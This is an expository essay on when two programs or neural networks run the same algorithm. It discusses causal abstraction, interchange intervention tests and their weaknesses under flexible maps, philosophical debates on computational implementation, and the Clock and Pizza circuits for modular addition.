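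Blass and colleagues then ask whether one person with one purpose could at least group programs by algorithm. This would require that if A is the same algorithm as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. Their counterexample comes from Blass's way of alphabetizing exam papers. He divides them into small piles, sorts each pile by insertion, and merges the piles in pairs. If every pile has one paper, this is mergesort, and if there is only one pile, it is insertion sort. Slightly changing the pile size hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but enough slight changes turn one method into the other.

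I find this less a fault in precise criteria than a familiar kind of vagueness.

The same puzzle arises over how many grains of sand make a heap, but people can still draw a precise line for a particular purpose. Here, the growth in the number of comparisons provides a line without singling out any pile size. If Blass never lets a pile exceed some fixed size, the number of comparisons grows like $n \log n$, whether the limit is 5 papers or 500. If he instead keeps the number of piles constant, it grows like $n^2$. Raising the size limit or the number of piles by one never changes the growth, so small changes of this kind can't lead from one group to the other. Blass and colleagues note that the two series don't meet once the number of papers can vary. Euclid's method and the stored string are harder cases, since competent people can have good reasons for opposite verdicts on the same pair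 of programs.

### Algorithms as equations

Moschovakis is more hopeful about a definition. He identifies an algorithm with a system of equations that may define a function in terms of itself. For mergesort, the main equation is

$$\mathrm{sort}(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u \text{ has at most one item,} \\ \mathrm{merge}(\mathrm{sort}(h_1(u)),\, \mathrm{sort}(h_2(u))) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

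where $h_1(u)$ and $h_2(u)$ are the two halves of the list $u$, and another equation defines the merging. The equations leave open which half to sort first, or whether to sort both at once. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, has to settle this, and different compilers settle it differently. But the proof that mergesort needs at most $n \log_2 n$ comparisons uses only the equations, so it covers all the resulting machines. Moschovakis concludes that the equations determine the algorithm and that the machines are implementations of it.

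According to Moschovakis, two systems of equations give the same algorithm if you can turn one into the other by reordering the equations and relabeling, one-to-one, the values they define. Under this strict standard, if a program needs the same intermediate result twice, computing it twice and computing it once for reuse count as different algorithms. Moschovakis accepts this and describes the program that reuses the result as an optimization of the other. But he also thinks the theory needs coarser relations that ignore such changes.

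Moschovakis argued that no machine represents mergesort faithfully. *Algorithms vs. Machines* responded by constructing a state machine meant to describe mergesort at its natural level of abstraction. The two sides disagree about what kind of object an algorithm is, but their views on when two algorithms are the same are closer than they appear.

For their main claim, Blass and colleagues need only one pair of programs that people can reasonably count as the same for one purpose and different for another, and the two versions of Euclid's method are such a pair. Moschovakis instead needs the important results about algorithms, such as proofs of correctness and limits on the resources they use, to depend only on what his matching systems of equations have in common. This could be true even though his criterion departs from ordinary usage, for example by separating the division and subtraction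 versions of Euclid's method.

Moschovakis, in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*, compares his project to defining real numbers as sequences of fractions that close in on a value. Many sequences represent the same number, so the definition has to include a rule for when two of them do. A definition of "algorithm" would likewise need a rule for when two programs express the same algorithm, but mathematicians agree on the rule for real numbers, and there is no such agreement for programs. Moschovakis also concedes that his algorithms don't specify how to solve their equations, which is a weakness in his view.

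The two sides don't contradict each other, because Moschovakis doesn't claim that his criterion is right for every purpose. He writes that algorithms are "not absolute, but relative to a set of 'given' operations". For mergesort, these include comparing two items. For Euclid's method, they could include division or only subtraction. So his definition, too, can be used to decide whether two procedures are the same algorithm only after someone has chosen the given operations.

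### Matching at some level or other

In an appendix to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) argue that definitions collapse if they count two networks as running the same algorithm whenever their circuits match at *some* level of abstraction. Such definitions might otherwise avoid the need to choose a level. Their theorem is about any two networks that give the same outputs on a task. Sun and Toneva's own measure of whether networks share an algorithm depends on a chosen level.

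The argument starts by describing each network with only two variables, its input and its output. Any two networks that compute the same function have the same description at this level, so "same algorithm" means no more than "same function". For example, a lookup table for the twelve-hour dial would run the same algorithm as a circuit that adds angles. This step is valid unless we rule out descriptions that omit everything between input and output, but that would restrict the levels of description, which the definition was supposed to avoid.

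Another option is to look in the opposite direction and count two circuits as the same algorithm if both are correct simplifications of some more detailed circuit. Sun and Toneva show how to build such a circuit for any pair by running the two side by side and averaging their outputs. Averaging causes a small problem, because patching one circuit doesn't change the average in the way it changes that circuit's own output. For example, if both circuits output 2 for 8 + 6 and you patch one so that on its own it would output 7, the average still includes the other circuit's output, which favors 2.

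The construction works if you compare each circuit with its own half of the combined network, before the averaging. It can also be made to work for the final output. Let $o_1$ and $o_2$ be the logits from the two halves and $h$ the logits from a third copy that you leave alone, and replace the average with

$$o_1 + o_2 - h.$$

If you patch only one half, the other half cancels $h$, leaving exactly the output of the patched circuit. So any two circuits with the same outputs have a common implementation, and this definition also fails to distinguish between them.

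The last part of the theorem is more surprising, and its proof has a gap. Sun and Toneva claim that if each circuit has an idle variable, one you can change without ever affecting the output, then you can translate either circuit into the other, one-to-one, so that interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other. They use the fact that lists of real numbers of one length can be paired one-to-one with lists of any other length. This lets them pack the values of one circuit's working variables into the other circuit's idle variable.

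The packing is possible, but it doesn't preserve the effects of interventions. Changing a working variable can change the first circuit's answer, while changing the idle variable can't change the second's. Their definition of a translation requires these effects to match, and their only support for the match is that it is "easy to see." You could make the effects match by letting a translated intervention overwrite the second circuit's answer directly, but then you would learn nothing from the match about how either circuit works.

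The main conclusion still holds, because the two-variable description is enough to establish it. Requiring two circuits to match at *every* level would be no better than requiring them to match at some level. The complete circuit is one of the levels, so the two circuits would have to be identical, and the $2^{500}$ networks that differ only in which weights are doubled and halved would all run different algorithms.

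Neither result rules out a single privileged level that depends on the program itself and not on anyone's purpose. Someone who believes in such a level would have to say where it lies for Euclid's method, and whether division counts as one step or several. Blass and colleagues' examples make it doubtful that the programs alone determine the answer.

### Stating the level

Without a privileged level, "these programs are the same algorithm" is incomplete, just like "the shop is on the left". The full claim is that they are the same algorithm relative to $L$, where $L$ specifies the variables to compare, the operations that count as single steps, and any resource use that matters.

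Once someone has chosen $L$, the claim that two procedures are the same algorithm can be false. Suppose $L$ records only the smaller of Euclid's two numbers, each time it changes. From 36 and 10, the division and subtraction versions both go through 10, 6, 4 and 2, and they also match on every other pair of numbers, so they are the same algorithm relative to this $L$. The nearest-multiple version goes through 10, 4 and 2, so it is a different algorithm relative to this $L$. If $L$ records every subtraction instead, the division and subtraction versions also differ.

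The analogy with breadth-first search therefore offers only limited support. The two search programs are the same algorithm at a level of description that includes the waiting line but ignores how memory stores it. To compare the Clock and the Pizza in the same way, someone has to specify which variables correspond to the waiting line and then check that both networks compute them.

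## Causal abstraction: testing whether a network runs an algorithm

To check that a network computes some variable, a researcher has to say where in the network the variable is and how changing it should affect the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) turn both requirements into a formal test in *Causal Abstraction*. They point out that anyone who has a network can get low-level causal facts about it by listing its weights and activations, but people still lack a simpler algorithm that describes the network faithfully. Their theory defines when an algorithm does so.

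### The condition

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the others. To intervene on a variable, you replace its rule with a fixed value and leave the other rules alone. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations. An algorithm is also a causal model, usually with far fewer variables.

The main example in Geiger and colleagues is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, and the task is to say whether $(x_1 = x_2)$ has the same truth value as $(x_3 = x_4)$. The answer for A, A, B, B is true because both pairs match, and the answer for A, B, C, D is true because neither does. For A, B, C, C it is false. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results:

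$$y_1 = [x_1 = x_2], \qquad y_2 = [x_3 = x_4], \qquad z = [y_1 = y_2],$$

where square brackets stand for the truth value of the statement inside them. Call this the tree algorithm, since its two branches meet at $z$.

An abstraction map $\tau$ assigns each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping group of activations and a rule for translating those activations into a value of the variable. It can leave some activations out. In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for this task, the map assigns four first-layer neurons to $y_1$ and another four to $y_2$.

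Let $N$ be the network and $P$ the algorithm, and let $\mathrm{run}(N, i)$ be the values of all the network's variables after an intervention $i$. Some interventions on the network translate into interventions on the algorithm, and $\omega(i)$ is the translation of $i$. Then $P$ is a causal abstraction of $N$ under $\tau$ if

$$\tau(\mathrm{run}(N, i)) = \mathrm{run}(P, \omega(i))$$

for every $i$ that has a translation. On the left, you intervene on the network, let it finish, and then translate the result. On the right, you translate the intervention first and carry it out on the algorithm. Setting the inputs counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm also have to give the same answers in ordinary use.

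### Transplanting a truth value

Researchers don't know in advance which activations represent "false", so they copy them from the network's run on an input for which the variable is false. They call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. The input that supplies the activations is the source, and the input whose run receives them is the base.

For example, the base input could be A, A, B, B and the source input A, B, C, C. In the base run, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both true, so $z$ is true. In the source run, $y_1$ is false. Putting that value into the base run makes $y_1$ false while $y_2$ stays true, so $z$ becomes false. If the network runs the tree algorithm, then copying the values of the four neurons for $y_1$ from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer from true to false.

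On its own this is a weak test, because the correct answer for the source is also false, so neurons that carried the finished answer would pass. A better source is A, B, C, D. The base and source then both give true, but the transplant should give false, because it carries over only the first pair's mismatch. Similarly, in the illustration in Geiger and colleagues, the base and source are both false on their own, and the transplant should give true.

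Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If $T$ is a set of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$, and $b \leftarrow s$ means a run on $b$ with the chosen variable taken from $s$, then

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{(b,s) \in T} \big[\, N(b \leftarrow s) = P(b \leftarrow s) \,\big].$$

With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, and so 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs for each variable. Setting both variables from separate sources gives 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues report that their hand-built network passes every test. For larger tasks, researchers have to test a sample of the combinations. On a yes-or-no task with balanced answers, guessing scores about 50%, so an accuracy of 80% is only about 30 percentage points better than guessing.

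Trained networks often spread a variable across many neurons that also carry other information. Researchers therefore apply an invertible change of coordinates $\phi$ to a layer's activations, swap some of the new coordinates between the two runs, and use $\phi^{-1}$ to turn the result back into activations. In distributed alignment search, $\phi$ is a rotation trained until the patched network's outputs match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that this works for the tree algorithm in a network trained on hierarchical equality, even though a person reading the network's weights would see no sign of the algorithm. Because training $\phi$ uses the algorithm's answers as targets, some of the success could come from $\phi$ rather than the network.

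### One network, several algorithms

The hand-built network has correct abstractions besides the tree. One is a lookup table with 81 rows. Like the input-and-output description in Sun and Toneva's argument, the table has no intermediate variables to intervene on, so it meets the condition as long as the network answers correctly. The network therefore implements both the table and the tree, even though it doesn't store the 81 rows anywhere.

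An algorithm between these two computes $y_1$ and then computes the answer from $y_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ in a single step. It makes the same predictions as the tree about transplanting $y_1$, but none about transplanting $y_2$.

These algorithms are compatible, because each coarser one follows from the tree. Geiger and colleagues show that any abstraction map amounts to dropping some variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the algorithm treats alike. Some descriptions can't be ranked by coarseness, such as the algorithm that keeps only $y_1$ and the one that keeps only $y_2$. The same was true of the ways of sorting hours on the dial.

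Not every coarsening is correct, though, even if it gets every answer right. Geiger and colleagues give an example that doesn't meet their own condition. Their network finds the larger of two positive numbers with three neurons,

$$\max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \qquad x_1 + x_2,$$

and outputs half their total. For 5 and 3, the neurons are 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. They drop the third neuron and merge the first two into one variable that records only which number is larger. The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and copies it to the output.

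If we now transplant the values of the first two neurons from a run on 1 and 4, where they are 0 and 3, into the run on 5 and 3, the network outputs $(0 + 3 + 8)/2 = 5.5$. The algorithm now treats the second number as larger, so it outputs 3. A better abstraction keeps the size of the gap between the numbers, adds it to their sum, and halves the result, which correctly predicts 5.5. Both algorithms always find the maximum, but only the second describes how this network does it.

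We can now define when two networks share an algorithm. Two networks share $P$, relative to a class $M$ of permitted abstraction maps, if $P$ is a causal abstraction of each network under some map in $M$. The two maps can pick out different neurons, and different numbers of them. In practice, nobody expects a perfect match in trained networks, so a researcher would require both accuracies to exceed some cutoff. She also has to choose a $P$ with intermediate variables, or the lookup table will make all networks with the same answers count as the same. (Sun and Toneva avoid naming an algorithm by comparing sets of implementations, but they too need to say which maps are allowed.)

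### Any algorithm fits if the map is free

The choice of $M$ matters enormously. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. All networks that solve hierarchical equality would then share the tree algorithm, along with every other algorithm that gives the right answers. The theorem has five assumptions:

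- *Countable inputs.* It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as with strings of text or digital images.
- *No lost information.* Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- *Reachable answers.* For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer, without a tie.
- *Enough room.* The network can give each variable of the algorithm a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
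- *Correct answers.* The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. The second can fail, for instance when ReLU turns different negative totals into zero. But Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if activations are exact real numbers.

The proof constructs $\phi$ one layer at a time. Suppose a layer has three activations, and the first new coordinate should hold $y_1$. We can choose $\phi$ so that each coordinate identifies the whole input on its own. For example, A, A, B, B might become (17, 17, 17) and A, B, C, C might become (23, 23, 23). Each input can have its own number because there are more real numbers than inputs. The first coordinate then determines $y_1$, since we can translate 17 as "true" and 23 as "false".

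Transplanting the first coordinate produces (23, 17, 17). No ordinary input gives a mixed list like this, so the choices made so far don't determine which activations $\phi^{-1}$ should turn it into. But the list identifies both inputs, so you can work out that the tree algorithm would return false. You then define $\phi^{-1}(23, 17, 17)$ to be some activations from which the network returns false. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the network's output changes continuously, all activations close enough to these give the same result, so there are enough for each mixed list to have its own.

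The network passes every test, but only because whoever built $\phi$ already knew the algorithm's outputs. It would pass whether or not it ever compares the first two objects. To align a different algorithm, you would send some of the mixed lists to different activations. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

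Real computers also have finite precision. If a network stores each activation in 16 bits, a coordinate has at most 65,536 values, so it can't uniquely label more inputs than that. The theorem shows that the definition is too permissive, but how likely it is to mislead researchers in practice depends on which maps they can train.

### What trained maps can do

Sutter and colleagues first trained small three-layer networks on hierarchical equality, with four numbers for each object and 16 neurons per layer. These networks answered more than 99% of ordinary inputs correctly. The researchers then tried to align several algorithms with them, using the original neurons, rotations, and flexible maps that are themselves invertible neural networks. The tree's accuracy fell substantially in the third layer with rotations but was close to perfect in every layer with the flexible maps.

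The most flexible maps still reached over 80% accuracy for the tree on untrained networks with random weights. This is well above guessing, even though these networks clearly weren't running the algorithm.

For one algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer in one step. Further experiments suggested that the trained network does retain the identity of the first object, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the limited capacity of their maps. If they're right, a map with more capacity might succeed. But for now the result is some evidence that trainable maps are less permissive than the theorem allows.

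Their second task was indirect object identification. A typical input is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should be completed with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. It outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. The example is ABBA, so transplanting the variable's value from an ABAB sentence should change the answer to "Kristi".

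They tested this on models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but the flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models of every size. The maps did somewhat worse on the two smallest models after training, perhaps because those models' activations had become harder to separate.

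A network that can't do a task can still match an algorithm for it perfectly on tests where the base and source inputs differ. In these tests, the transplant can produce activations that no ordinary input produces, and a flexible map can send those to activations that give the right answer. When the base and the source are the same input, the transplant changes nothing, so the network fails on any input it gets wrong. Geiger and colleagues note that accuracy on tests of this second kind is just ordinary accuracy. Requiring good ordinary accuracy as well would rule out the untrained networks, but not a trained network that does the task in some other way, which is the case that matters for comparing algorithms.

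The results for rotations were more encouraging. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. A rotation came close only at the end of training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. This is what you'd expect if the rotation were detecting something the model had learned. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model on the ordinary task, which suggests the rotation had learned some of the task itself.

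### Rocks, walls and neurons

Philosophers had a similar dispute about physical objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. A rock passes through a series of distinct physical states over any period, so you can pair those states with the successive states of any automaton. A few years later, John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in it had the program's structure.

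David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's pairing covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a real implementation would also have gone through the right states if circumstances had been different. But he found this requirement too weak. An object with a clock and an adjustable dial can meet it for any automaton without inputs. If the object also records its inputs and produces the right outputs, it can meet the requirement for automata with inputs too. Chalmers therefore added that a computation's state must have separate parts that correspond to separate parts of the physical system.

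Interchange interventions directly test what would have happened in other circumstances, so causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's first requirement, but the maps in the proof by Sutter and colleagues still meet it. Their assumption that no layer loses information plays much the same role as Chalmers's input memory. The problem for networks is narrower than the one about walls. A wall doesn't produce documents, while the theorem only covers networks that already give the right answers, so it makes claims about *how* a network does a task trivial without affecting claims about *what* the network does.

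Chalmers's second requirement, that every variable occupy its own neurons, would block the proof, because each new coordinate in the proof depends on a whole layer. Nobody could then build the answers into $\phi$. But the requirement would also rule out rotations, and therefore any algorithm whose variables are spread over shared neurons. Interpretability researchers have good reason to think such sharing is common. For example, one neuron responds to both cat faces and cars.

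Even separate neurons don't guarantee a unique algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many algorithms compute XOR with simple logical steps. One computes "at least one" and "both", and answers true if the first holds without the second. Another computes "only the first" and "only the second", and answers true if either holds. Neither is a coarser version of the other, because the first algorithm's intermediate values don't show which input was 1, while the second's are the same for two 0s as for two 1s.

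Méloux and colleagues listed the XOR network's circuits and ran each one with everything else deleted. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each of these had 535.8 interpretations that read its neurons as logical steps consistent with the activations. They also searched in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

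The researchers repeated the search on networks that computed various logical functions. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one successful mapping. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the researchers only searched circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

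These numbers overstate how many algorithms a network runs, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and can count a circuit with a few unnecessary connections separately from the same circuit without them. The more worrying result for algorithm identity is that both candidates passed in one network. Two algorithms can both be correct without conflict when one is a coarser version of the other, but the competing algorithms here may not be related in that way.

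The tasks were also very easy. XOR has four possible inputs, so apart from added noise there are only 16 pairs of base and source for each variable, which gives a wrong algorithm few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as they added functions, up to four. This suggests that richer tasks allow fewer explanations, but making the network larger may not have the same effect. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, though, so it's hard to say how much this shows about large models.

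### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only rotations. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a network keeps each variable in its own set of directions in a layer's activations. With this restriction, the test can distinguish some algorithms that it can't distinguish with an unrestricted map.

Suppose a lookup network computes hierarchical equality with three shapes. It has one hidden layer of 81 neurons, each active for a different input. Neurons for inputs whose correct output is true add 1 to a total, and the others subtract 1. The network outputs true if the total is positive. This network meets all five assumptions of the theorem, so some free map aligns the tree algorithm with it.

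No rotation does. After a rotation, the patched activations are one part of the source's activations plus the complementary part of the base's. The total is therefore $u(s) + v(b)$, where $u$ depends only on the source and $v$ only on the base. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be sources whose first pair does and doesn't match, and let $b^+$ and $b^-$ be bases whose second pair does and doesn't match. If you transplant $y_1$, the tree algorithm requires

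$$u(s^+) + v(b^+) > 0, \qquad u(s^-) + v(b^-) > 0,$$
$$u(s^+) + v(b^-) \le 0, \qquad u(s^-) + v(b^+) \le 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities in the first line gives a positive sum, and adding the two in the second gives a sum of zero or less. But both sums contain the same four terms, so they must be equal. So at least one of the four tests has to fail, whatever rotation you choose.

Rotations can mislead because the same argument applies to any layer whose activations go straight into a weighted sum for the output, even if the network computed $y_1$ and $y_2$ earlier. This probably explains why rotations did badly in the third layer of the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained, since they define the output scores as weighted sums of the last layer's activations. A researcher who tested only that layer would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the tree algorithm.

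The linear representation hypothesis may also be false for some variables. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle in language models' activations, and numbers arranged in a helix. A circle isn't necessarily a problem, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it, and the abstraction map can then translate each point on it into a day. Rotations fail when no set of directions separates the variable from everything else. A researcher who gets a low accuracy then can't tell whether the network uses a different algorithm or the same one with the variable encoded in a more complicated way.

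Another proposal is to allow complex maps but penalize them, for example by scoring each map as

$$\mathrm{IIA} - \lambda\, C(\phi),$$

where $C$ measures the map's complexity and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This assumes that simple maps are more likely to reflect how the network itself uses its activations. There is something to be said for that, because the next layer can only take weighted sums and apply a simple rule to them. If a map needs many layers to extract a variable, the next layer probably can't use that variable directly, though several later layers together might.

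$C$ and $\lambda$ are hard to choose. Suppose a rotation gets 90% and an eight-layer map gets 100%. A small penalty favors the eight-layer map and a large one favors the rotation, and Sutter and colleagues say that no principled way to make this trade-off is available. The same argument arose years earlier about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A complex enough probe can learn to compute the variable on its own. Researchers proposed several ways to measure or control for this, but they did not settle the argument.

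Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuits didn't single out one explanation either, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That's sensible for changing one network's behavior but less helpful for deciding whether two networks share an algorithm, since the answer could depend on which of several equally useful explanations a researcher happened to find for each.

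Testing a map on new inputs is more promising. The map in the proof is essentially a huge table of answers, so it doesn't cover inputs it wasn't built for. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for indirect object identification on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But the new inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a relevant way. The high scores on untrained networks also came from held-out tests, but those tests reused names from training.

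It would also help to test the maps on networks whose algorithms are known. The lookup network is a useful control for hierarchical equality because it gets every answer right without comparing the pairs separately. If a class of maps also aligns the tree algorithm with this network, finding the tree in two trained networks is no evidence that they solve the task in the same way. An untrained network is a weaker control because it can only show that a map is performing the whole task itself.

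## Modular addition: whether the Clock and Pizza circuits are one algorithm

The Clock and the Pizza both begin by placing numbers on a circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. A network stores each point as the cosine and sine of its angle, so 8 becomes (−0.5, −0.87) and 6 becomes (−1, 0). Both sides of the dispute accept this, but they disagree about how trained networks get from those two points to 2 o'clock, the sum of 8 and 6 on the dial.

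### Adding 8 and 6 both ways

The Clock adds the angles: 240° + 180° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. Since the network has coordinates instead of angles, it has to use the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta, \qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

For 240° and 180° these give (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. Every term multiplies a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. ReLU neurons are poor at this because they never multiply one input by another. Attention heads can multiply by weights that depend on the input, so they are better at it.

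The Pizza adds the coordinates, which gives (−1.5, −0.87). An arrow from the center of the dial to this point has a direction of 210° and a length of 2cos(30°) ≈ 1.73. (The usual description of the Pizza averages the points instead, which halves the length but doesn't change the direction.) The arrow points halfway between the two inputs, at half their sum of 420°, so doubling its angle gives the answer.

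The doubling matters because 1 + 1 is also 2, but its arrow points to 30°, in the opposite direction. The arrows for all sums that equal 2 lie on one line through the center and can point either way along it. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the dial, which give the Pizza its name. Twice 30° and twice 210° are both 60° after removing full turns, so doubling merges the two slices.

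A network can roughly double an angle using absolute values, since

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. If you follow the worked recipe in Zhong and colleagues for 8 + 6, you get an arrow at about 63°, which is closer to 2 o'clock than to any other hour.

The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. For any two angles,

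$$(\cos\alpha + \cos\beta,\; \sin\alpha + \sin\beta) = 2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\big(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\big).$$

The direction of the arrow depends on the sum, but its length depends on the difference. The length is 2 when the inputs are equal, about 0.52 when they are five hours apart, and zero when they are opposite. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all cancel, even though their answers are 8, 10 and 12. If $\gamma$ is the angle of a possible answer, the logits from one circle are

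$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\big|\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma).$$

Trained networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different frequencies. On a circle of frequency $k$, adding one to a number moves it $k$ positions around the circle. With 59 positions, 0 and 29 are 177° apart at frequency 1 but only about 6° apart at frequency 2, so a Pizza circuit using the second frequency can handle the pairs that one using the first can't.

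### The evidence for two algorithms

Neel Nanda and colleagues discovered the Clock in 2023 while studying grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts getting new ones right. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, they found wave patterns of a few frequencies in the weights and activations, and concluded that the attention heads were multiplying coordinates to add angles. They tested this explanation with ablations.

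Zhong and colleagues then asked what a similar network would do if its attention couldn't multiply. They introduced an attention rate $r$ that mixes the learned attention weights $M$ with constant ones $J$:

$$M' = rM + (1-r)J.$$

At $r = 1$ the network is an ordinary transformer, and at $r = 0$ its attention does not depend on the input. Two measures are meant to sort networks into Clocks and Pizzas without the need to inspect each one by hand.

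*Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two inputs. A Pizza adds the two embeddings directly, so a small change to either has the same effect and the score is 1. In a Clock, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects for a given pair of inputs is $\cos(\alpha-\beta)$, which averages zero over all pairs. The team's main Pizza example scored 99.4% and their main Clock example scored 33.4%, so the latter differed noticeably from an ideal Clock.

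*Distance irrelevance* is computed from the logits for the correct answers. It divides the typical spread of these logits among input pairs with the same difference by their spread over all pairs. A Pizza should score near 0, because the difference between the inputs determines how strong the signal is. The example Pizza scored 0.17 and the example Clock scored 0.85. In an exact Clock, all the correct logits are equal and the ratio would be zero divided by zero, so a trained Clock's score reflects the pattern of small errors in its logits.

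The best evidence for two algorithms came from keeping one circle in the embeddings and deleting the rest. The Pizza's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the inputs, as its formula predicts, while the Clock's accuracy didn't vary with the difference. In the Pizza network with a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. The Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the Clock network got all of them right with three.

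The team found a fairly sharp transition from Pizzas to Clocks as they increased the attention rate, and wider networks needed a higher rate to become Clocks. But these results only cover networks with circular embeddings, about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left those networks for later work. So even if the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm, networks may learn others for modular addition.

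### Remainders and approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza circuits follow the same abstract plan, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. They accept that the two circuits can compute their features in very different ways.

The exact theorem lets you replace one large problem with several small ones. For example, to add 58 and 43 on a dial with 91 positions, you can work with remainders after dividing by 7 and 13, since 91 = 7 × 13. Dividing by 7 leaves remainders of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. Dividing by 13 leaves 6 and 4, which add up to 10. The only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Adding directly gives the same answer, because 58 + 43 = 101, which is 10 on this dial. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number as long as the divisors share no factors.

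Mathematicians call each of these lists a coset. A neuron can pick out one coset if the neuron's frequency divides the size of the dial. On the twelve-hour dial, a neuron of frequency 4 turns 120° for every hour, so it has the same activation at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock. If it peaks at 12, its activation is positive at those four hours and negative at the other eight.

Most frequencies don't divide the dial evenly, and on a dial with a prime number of positions, such as 59, only 1 does. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the definition of a coset. A neuron of frequency 5 on the twelve-hour dial turns 150° for every hour, so five hours turn it 750°, which is two full turns plus 30°. If you list the hours in steps of five (12, 5, 10, 3, 8 and so on), neighbouring hours on the list therefore produce similar activations. A neuron that peaks at 12 is positive for 2, 7, 12, 5 and 10, which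 are consecutive when the list wraps around. These hours form an *approximate coset*, a run of numbers that produce similar but not identical activations in the neuron.

Their plan, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, has a network choose a small number of frequencies and, for each one, use neurons that respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. Each frequency then gives every candidate $c$ a score that is highest at the right answer, and the network adds up the scores:

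$$h(c) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\frac{2\pi f_j (c-a-b)}{n}.$$

A wrong answer may do well on one frequency, but it is unlikely to do well on all $m$ of them.

They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If a network picks its frequencies at random, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

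With a modulus of 59, five frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score, and nine are enough with a modulus of 5,900. The exact theorem needs similarly few frequencies, because a number $n$ has at most $\log_2 n$ prime factors.

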